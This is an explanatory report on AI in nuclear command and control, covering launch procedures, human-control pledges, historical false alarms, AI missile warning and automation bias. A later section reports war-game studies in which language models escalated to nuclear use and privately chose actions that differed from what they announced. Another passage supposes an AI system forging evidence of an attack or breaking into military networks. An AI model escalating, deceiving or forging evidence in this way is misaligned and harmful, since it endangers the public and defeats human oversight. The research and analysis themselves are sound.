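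The Personnel Reliability Program supports the two-person rule by screening people before they work with nuclear weapons and monitoring them afterwards. Supervisors and medical staff look for drug and alcohol misuse, mental illness, money trouble and other signs of unreliability, and can suspend a person's access. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and kept quiet, although they had all passed the screening and were supposed to watch one another. Cheating on a test is far less serious than launching a missile, but the case suggests that two people who work together every day are not fully independent checks.

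### From the president to the launch crew

The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and takes advice from the defence secretary and senior officers, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Broadly, a launch order goes through five steps.

1. The president chooses from attack options that planners have prepared in advance. Advisers join a conference if there is time, but none of them has a veto.
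2. The president reads a code from a personal card to officers at a military command centre, who confirm that the caller really is the president.
3. The command centre turns the choice into a short coded message and sends it to the forces.
4. Each launch crew compares the codes in the message with codes from its own safe.
5. If they match, the crew unlocks the weapons and at least two people act together to fire them.

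The checks in steps 2 to 5 all test whether the order is genuine. The officers at the command centre confirm who is speaking, and the crews confirm where the message came from. Nobody in those steps has the job of asking whether an attack is really under way or whether retaliation makes sense. Someone might raise those questions in the conference at step 1, but the president can overrule that person or skip the conference.

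The military designed the system this way because crews that stopped to weigh the merits of an order would undermine the "always" half of the always/never requirement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for Minuteman duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Robert Kehler, a former commander of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2017 that officers must refuse an illegal order. This legal check is limited because military lawyers review the prepared options beforehand, so a president who picks one gives an order that appears lawful. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly added a check of his own by telling commanders to confirm any nuclear order with him or the secretary of state before carrying it out. He had no clear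 authority to do so, and nothing obliges a successor to do the same.

### Other nuclear states

Britain relies much more on people than on locks. Only the prime minister can authorise a nuclear strike, and officers on shore and on board must confirm that the order is genuine, but a British submarine crew does not need an unlock code from outside the boat. When officials considered locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected to the implication that its senior officers might disobey orders. Each new prime minister also writes sealed instructions for submarine commanders to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government, and each boat keeps them in a safe. Britain is therefore less protected than the United States against a crew that acts on its own, but can be more confident that its submarines could retaliate.

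Russia has the best-known system for retaliating after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union put Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, into service in 1985, when Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow within minutes. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, later described how it worked. The leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves, flashes and radiation, and test whether the links to the military leadership were intact. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

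Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version without the duty officers, according to Yarynich. Other accounts describe Perimeter as more automatic than he does. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but outsiders do not know how much Russia has changed it since.

Much less is public about China, India and Pakistan. In China, authority over nuclear weapons lies with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. According to a report cited by Saalman and prepared for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US research centre, orders would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. That would save time and leave fewer people to object.

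India published a short description of its system in 2003. Only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and an Executive Council chaired by the national security adviser gives advice and carries out the decision. The government has also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation but has not disclosed who is in them. Pakistan has a National Command Authority of politicians and generals. Pakistani officials say that their weapons have coded locks and that no one person can operate them, but outsiders have not confirmed these claims.

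North Korea has gone furthest in publicly adopting a policy of nuclear launch when no leader can give the order. A 2022 law requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may be a standing order to officers rather than a description of a machine.

### Promises that a human will decide

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use. The Biden administration made the broadest promise in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, an official statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a person in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that reach the president before any order.

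Two officials from that administration, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss the promise's origins in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview from March 2026. McGuire suggested a statement on AI in 2021, after a national commission had recommended one, and recalls that defence officials found the idea odd. He thinks the sentence got into the review partly because those officials had more pressing things to argue about. He also considers it "profoundly wrong" to read the promise as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control. He expects AI to greatly improve early warning, and thinks only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

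The 2022 promise is a policy, so a later administration can drop it without asking Congress. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman found that the administration had not explicitly overturned the earlier review. The head of US Strategic Command repeated the promise almost word for word to the Senate in March 2025. For conventional weapons, the United States promises only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard. Saalman notes that the difference could cause confusion over aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

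Britain and France adopted versions of the American commitment in 2022, according to Vaddi. In a joint paper for that year's conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments promised to maintain human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This promise too is a statement of policy, with no inspections or penalties.

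In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This mattered diplomatically because China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. But it covers only the decision, not the information used to make it, and the two governments did not define human control or agree on a way to verify it. Vaddi, who worked on the diplomacy, said of the two governments' matching sentences, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". A year later, in a white paper on arms control, China returned to its pre-2024 wording, which says "relevant weapons systems" must be under human control but does not specifically mention nuclear ones. Saalman reads this as a sign that China's position could change. China and India have also declined to endorse the *Blueprint for Action*, a 2024 declaration on military AI that supports human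 control over nuclear use and has 63 signatories.

Congress addressed the issue in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws, shows that the section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It gives three examples of what AI should leave intact:

- how weapons systems function;
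- how forces validate messages from those in command;
- the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

The section contains no prohibition or penalty. Its examples concern what happens after the president has decided and whether a message is authentic, and existing safeguards cover both fairly well. Congress mostly welcomed the use of AI in early warning, but urged care that it not expose strategic weapons to compromise.

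FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists no AI provision in the fiscal 2026 act, though it covers only selected provisions. The fiscal 2027 act may include a much firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would also require written approval from a very senior defence official for AI used to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch.

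By mid-November the full Senate had not taken up its committee's draft, and staff were negotiating a compromise with the House. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that both chambers' bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed a final version. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the final text might appear within days. It was not yet clear whether that text would contain the launch ban.

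Even that ban would allow AI in most of the chain. Software could assess whether missiles were coming, rank the options and recommend one, as long as a person made the decision. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the broad principle of human control must be turned into operational safeguards, and none of the existing pledges does this. A president could satisfy most of them by glancing at a screen and agreeing with the recommendation. Experiments on how people treat machine advice can test whether such a person is really in control. None of the bilateral or allied statements covers Russia, which has the system closest to the one they are meant to rule out.

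### Would a government let a machine launch?

AI Frontiers argues that these pledges address an unlikely danger, because no government is likely to delegate the launch decision, now or in the future. It argues that AI is still making nuclear war more likely by speeding up arms races, misleading people and shortening the time to respond.

The case is partly technical. An AI system in charge of launch would have to withstand false data from an adversary, which has proved very hard to achieve, and there have been no nuclear exchanges to train it on. The case also relies on section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement. AI Frontiers concedes that technology may improve and that governments may change or ignore laws, so its argument depends mostly on politics. It says leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. In a democracy, proposing to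 hand that decision to AI could end a career, given that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power.

AI Frontiers adds that armed forces have little need for AI here, because nuclear plans mostly list large targets in advance, whereas conventional war requires finding and striking thousands of moving ones. One study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. These requests are useful evidence because they show what the armed forces tried to buy rather than what their leaders said, although a secret nuclear project might not appear in published requests.

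The legal part of the argument is weak, for the reasons given above. The political part is much better, but it assumes that the leader is alive. Soviet leaders were careful to protect their own power, yet they built Perimeter, a machine that AI Frontiers does not discuss, to move launch authority away from themselves. They were planning for a situation in which they could no longer decide for themselves and the alternatives were a machine, a few junior officers or no retaliation at all. To a leader planning for that situation, a machine that carries out standing instructions can look like a way to keep control after death.

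The technical objections are also less of an obstacle than they seem. Perimeter needed no data from past nuclear wars because its designers had reduced the problem to a few conditions that sensors could test. A government could use simple equipment to automate retaliation badly, long before anyone built an AI system that could do it well.

Still, if Yarynich was right about Perimeter, even the Soviet Union wanted people to take the last step, and in that respect the system supports AI Frontiers. Other governments that feared losing their leaders have also delegated to people. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, Britain has sealed letters, and India has alternative chains of command. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview says that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain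 of command but that Russia does.

How long this restraint lasts may depend on how vulnerable leaders think they and their weapons are, and AI could make them feel more vulnerable. AI Frontiers itself points out that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which said that American progress in tracking mobile missile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian fears of losing the ability to retaliate, and warned that the resulting arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI systems. A 2024 paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory raised a similar concern that AI and better sensors may make American submarines easier to find.

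A leader who is alive and in contact with the forces would therefore probably not let an AI system start a nuclear war. But at least one government has already let a machine make part of the launch decision, by determining that the leaders are probably dead and that somebody else may now fire, so the claim that no government will ever delegate launch to a machine is too strong.

### Genuine orders given for false reasons

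If an AI agent broke into an American military network and tried to send a launch order, it would need current authentication codes that matched those in the crews' safes, as well as the codes to unlock the weapons. It would then have to get past several officers in separate places who had trained to spot an irregular message. These barriers are of different kinds, so one flaw is unlikely to defeat them all. The safeguards protect well against unauthorised use, at least in the United States. Their strength is less certain in countries that publish little about them, and everywhere they depend on keeping the codes secret and the crews honest.

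None of these barriers would help if the agent fooled the president with false evidence of an attack, because the order to launch would be genuine. A longer code or a third key would not change that. Good training might even make a mistaken launch more likely, since crews practise carrying out valid orders quickly. False alarms put officers close to this situation during the cold war, and doubt about the warnings prevented a launch. Locks cannot provide that safeguard because they do not check whether a warning is true.

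## Missile warning and AI advice to commanders

The United States watches for missile attacks with satellites and radars. Infrared satellites can spot a rocket's hot exhaust almost anywhere on Earth soon after launch. Radars pick up echoes from the missile or its warhead, so they can detect it only once it rises above their horizon. Both send data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses whether North America is under attack and passes its assessment to other command centres.

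Around 1980, duty officers held a conference call whenever the sensors picked up something that might be a threatening missile, which happened 1,500 to 2,000 times a year. They judged fewer than 100 of these events a year to be possible threats to North America. For a more serious warning, they could call a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers and set off precautions such as launching airborne command posts. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

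A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and older radars about 15. For a missile fired from a submarine near the American coast, a 1960s radar system gave three to seven minutes. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning, reach the president and transmit an order. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

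The deadline is this tight mainly because US plans since the late 1970s have included the option of launching land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, and submarines at sea can wait, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

### Why the United States wants two kinds of sensor to agree

American officers look for confirmation of a missile attack from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, because whatever fools one kind is unlikely to fool the other. The military calls this dual phenomenology. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite, which detects heat from rocket exhaust, would not have confirmed the report. Sunlight reflected off clouds can look like exhaust to a satellite, but it produces no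 radar echo.

Some invented numbers show how much the second sensor adds. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten million days, the alarms would be as follows.

| | Days | One sensor gives an alarm | A second, independent sensor also gives one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 990 | 980 |
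| No attack | 9,999,000 | 9,999 | 10 |
| Chance that the attack is real | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% | about 99% |

After one alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 per cent, even though the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks. Attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber true ones. A second alarm raises the chance to about 99 per cent, provided the two sensors don't share a fault.

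Requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. It also delays the warning, because the radar cannot detect the missile until later in its flight. This is another instance of the always/never conflict, and a government that fears a surprise attack has a reason to act on the satellite warning alone.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

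On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a huge Soviet attack. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, included Brzezinski's account of it in his memoirs. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to phone Carter, the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

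The missiles on the warning display came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. By the time officers realised the mistake, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers stopped the alarm by checking the sensors directly. Neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

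A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command centres a message that tested the line and gave the number of missiles detected, normally "000". On 3 June some of the zeros turned into twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200, and its duty officers sent bomber crews to start their engines. The Pacific region's airborne command post took off. Again the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders stood the forces down. The error recurred on 6 June, after NORAD restored the same computer configuration to find the cause.

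About three minutes after the first false reading on 3 June, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but the alert still lasted 33 minutes, roughly the flight time of a missile from Russia. Officers called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes into the alert, although a later Senate inquiry found that every command post was already convinced by then that the data were wrong.

The false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensor itself. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had produced a signal like that of rocket exhaust. The alarm came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*), and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig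 and Postol, 2000) describes the tension over American plans to put new missiles in Europe.

Petrov reported that the alarm was false. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, he reasoned that a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, because a small one would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces. Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say that he prevented a nuclear war, because other officers would have tried to verify the alarm and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before they fired. The same reasoning would have suggested that the 1979 false alarm was a real attack, because the screens showed 2,200 missiles.

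The American alarms were easier to resolve because the errors arose in computers between the sensors and the commanders, so officers could check the original data. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter that a different fault might cause another false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, officers might have gone further in their response if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

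### Where AI is entering nuclear command

There is little public evidence about AI in nuclear command, and much of it concerns plans rather than working systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. That is a little hard to reconcile with what the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025. The general said that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions and saw opportunities to move towards adopting it in "the nuclear systems architecture" (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026).

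Missile warning has the most specific projects. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Both are development projects, and neither is evidence that an AI system now contributes to the warnings a president would receive. Existing warning systems automate some detection and tracking, but people interpret the results.

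The documented use of AI in intelligence is for conventional war. The US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. American agencies have also been trying out *large language models*, the type of AI behind chatbots. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, which exchange information with many ordinary sensors and networks. A summary that a chatbot wrote for some other purpose could therefore end up in an assessment that reaches the president, who might not know that AI was involved. Shanahan thinks this kind of indirect influence on nuclear decisions is all but certain to grow.

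The public record on AI in planning mostly concerns war games. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, told Jacobs for *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that major powers already use AI in war gaming, but that outsiders don't know how far it has entered real military decisions. AI could in principle also reroute messages around damaged communications links or flag intruders on a network, though as far as the public record shows, both uses remain proposals. They would become more relevant as the United States replaces old analogue equipment with digital systems, which Hays expects to bring speed and resilience but also new openings for cyberattack.

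### Would AI make warnings more reliable?

According to Agahi, AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or notice odd readings that point to a broken sensor. It might have helped in June 1980, when one message reported 200 missiles that no sensor had detected. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Shanahan is wary of AI in this role but accepts that it could improve early warning and make the tracking of an adversary's forces more consistent.

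The gain in accuracy could be large. Suppose that software in the invented example cut false alarms tenfold, to one day in 10,000, without missing any more attacks. The chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent. But false alarms would still happen, about once in 27 years instead of once in three. The officers on duty would probably never have seen one before, and they would have good statistical grounds for taking it more seriously than Petrov took his.

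Whether AI would give leaders more time is less clear. It can't slow the missiles, so it can save only the time that people now spend on analysis. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's analysis took only about three minutes, and procedures and caution caused the rest of the delay. A government might also use any time saved to demand a quicker decision, especially if it feared losing its own missiles.

Engineers can test detection software on thousands of missile tests and space launches, but they have to simulate a large missile attack because no country has ever suffered one. Deciding what a launch means is also harder than detecting it. In January 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a rocket off Norway, and officers alerted President Yeltsin. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments to study the northern lights. A better sensor would not have helped, because the mistake was about the rocket's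 purpose.

 

In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised false alarms by comparing a faulty display with the separate reports from satellites and radars. A system that merges these data into one assessment could remove that check. If the screen showed "attack, 97 per cent", an officer would need a way to see what each sensor had reported and why the software had reached that figure. Designers could keep the raw data available, but someone would still have to look at them, and people under time pressure often defer to machines.

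Brookings raises a related doubt about 1983. Soviet doctrine held that an incoming attack probably called for immediate retaliation, and we can't know whether an AI system trained on that doctrine would have suspected, as Petrov did, that a warning of only five missiles was false. The doubt is fair, but it somewhat overstates the human advantage. A different officer might have passed the alarm on, and a program could include a rule that very small attacks are implausible.

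Bad data can also do harm faster when AI processes it. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several groups of researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a nuclear crisis. The best-known experiment is described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the cold war superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

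On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was an accident.

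At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing badly.

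GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Nuclear threats seldom had their intended effect, as opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Press coverage has made these results harder to understand. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers to signalling in its headline, but Payne, quoted on the same page, refers to actual use. In the study, both sides signalled in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent. These are shares of games, which averaged about 16 turns, not shares of the models' individual choices. Jacobs reports that the models escalated further than their own reasoning justified in 86 per cent of games, but that figure is the share of games in which the accident rule took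 effect.

The game's rules probably explain part of the result, because they gave a player who wanted to win good reason to escalate. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough won outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but players were scored on territory, not lives.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this explanation. In their simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, AI players that set their own goals and described their moves freely avoided war. Giving one side extra tactical nuclear weapons made no difference, but when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they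 do not claim to have found the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training text, which contains much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

Payne's games also bear little resemblance to advising a president. Payne accepts this, and told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He worries that human strategists already take advice from models and that this shapes their discussions.

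*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested something closer to advice, found much lower figures. It asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend one of five actions in 76 crisis scenarios, with real nuclear states as the decision-makers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

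The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An adviser who asked only once would see one confident answer, without knowing that another run might have contradicted it. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

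Wording and setting also affect the results of other tests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in a game whose rules always made launching the best move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and stalemate was more common than all-out war.

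The objection that a game is not advice is therefore right about the 95 per cent figure, which does not estimate how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. It is weaker against the broader worry about AI advice. A goal of winning and a deadline made models escalate in these games, and a president's staff might well include both in a question to a model during a real crisis. The multiple-choice study had no human answers for comparison and allowed no follow-up questions. All of these results come from particular versions of models that developers keep replacing. Nobody has yet published a test of whether AI advice changes what an experienced national leader decides.

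### Misinformed use

The false alarms could have led, through honest error, to misinformed use, meaning a genuine order given for false reasons. A mistaken AI assessment could do the same. An adversary could also forge the evidence behind such an order, or a leader could order a first strike because an AI system had made it look safer than it was.

Forging an entire missile attack would be difficult because the forger would have to create false readings on infrared satellites and radars at the same time, or tamper with the computers that combine their data. In 1979 aircraft took off in response to a false display, but a comparison with the sensor data exposed the error.

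Faking the context of a warning is much easier. Shanahan lists faked audio or video of political and military leaders, false messages inside a military's own communications, and disinformation meant to distort the signs that analysts watch for. If such material persuaded officials that the chance of an attack on a particular day was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, then with the same sensors as before, a single alarm would imply about a 91 per cent chance of a real attack, instead of the correct 9 per cent. This would not require tampering with the warning system, but an ordinary false alarm would have to occur while officials believed the fake material.

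A third country or a terrorist group that wants two nuclear powers to fight might forge evidence that one is attacking the other, and an AI system pursuing its own goal could do the same. Accurate information can also mislead. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, amplify their existing blind spots and speed up escalation.

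Countries hide some of their nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that enough will survive an attack to retaliate. If AI could find these weapons reliably, a leader might believe that a first strike would disarm the enemy. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and an AI-supported strike has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent, and a missile from one surviving launcher could destroy a city. A leader who mistook the 99 per cent for the chance of destroying every launcher would badly overestimate the strike's chance of success.

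The opposing country might also overestimate how well its enemy can track its launchers, and fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. Shanahan warns that the mere perception of AI in an adversary's nuclear command could be destabilising, so a system could have this effect without working or even existing. If the tracking did work, the order to strike first might be based on accurate information, but it would still cause mass harm.

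Two-sensor confirmation helps against false warnings of an attack, but not against a forged speech or an overconfident estimate of what a first strike could achieve. For those, leaders depend on advisers who know where the information came from, direct contact with the other side, and enough time to use both. Policy partly determines how much time they have. Critics of the US practice of keeping Minuteman missiles ready for almost instant launch argue that taking them off high alert would make a false warning less likely to lead to war.

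## Human control, automation bias and distrust of algorithms

Extra time helps a president only if somebody uses it to question the warning. The British Post Office had years to question its accounting software, which showed money missing from local branches. Instead it wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran those branches, although a software fault was much more likely than hundreds of thefts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, when other evidence shows the machine is wrong.

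A human in the loop needs at least four things to work as a check: time to look, information that does not come from the machine, the skill to interpret it, and freedom to refuse. Not everyone who counts as a human in the loop has all four. The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. A Minuteman launch crew can confirm that an order is genuine, but has no information about whether it is justified and very little freedom to refuse it. A president is free to refuse, but has only a few minutes to decide and usually no experience of reading warning data.

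### Ten seconds to approve a strike

Campaigners and many governments want people to keep *meaningful human control* over weapons. Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase into diplomacy in 2013, but states have never agreed on a definition. It usually means that a person understands what an attack is likely to do, decides on it deliberately and can stop it in time. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact version, which requires that the system respond to morally relevant facts, such as the presence of civilians, and that at least one person understand the system well enough to answer for what it does.

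The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a weaker standard than human control. US diplomats have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement about the use of force differs from control over the weapon. A commander might therefore exercise that judgement hours in advance, by deciding where to switch a weapon on and what it may attack.

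Suppose software recommends bombing a building and an officer approves within ten seconds. If she has watched the building on live video for an hour, knows who is inside and can call off the aircraft, ten seconds is enough, and her approval satisfies either phrase. But if this is her fortieth approval of the morning and the screen shows only an address and a score, she has no basis for refusing.

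The second case looks like a clear failure of meaningful human control. But a defender could say that the general approved the software, chose the score at which it recommends an attack, and is responsible for the result. The American phrase is even easier to satisfy, because the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Neither phrase sets a minimum time or specifies what the officer must see.

A more informative test is to give reviewers some recommendations that the testers know are wrong and count how many they reject. Airports do this with baggage screeners by occasionally adding a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. Psychologists have run similar tests on automation since the 1990s.

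### Errors in a flight simulator

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot overlooks an engine fire that the computer didn't report. An *error of commission* is a wrong action taken on the machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the computer's advice.

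Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short flights in a basic simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid was right about 88 events, missed six and was wrong about six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

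| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall scores, with about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. That trade-off is good if all mistakes are equally serious, but very bad if a single error of commission could start a war.

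The students with the aid estimated its reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did telling students they must verify the aid's instructions or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about the two kinds of error helped a little. Those students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 after normal training, but they missed as many events when the aid gave no prompt. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner with no other task might have been more useful. Still, the result is discouraging for nuclear procedures that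 rely on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

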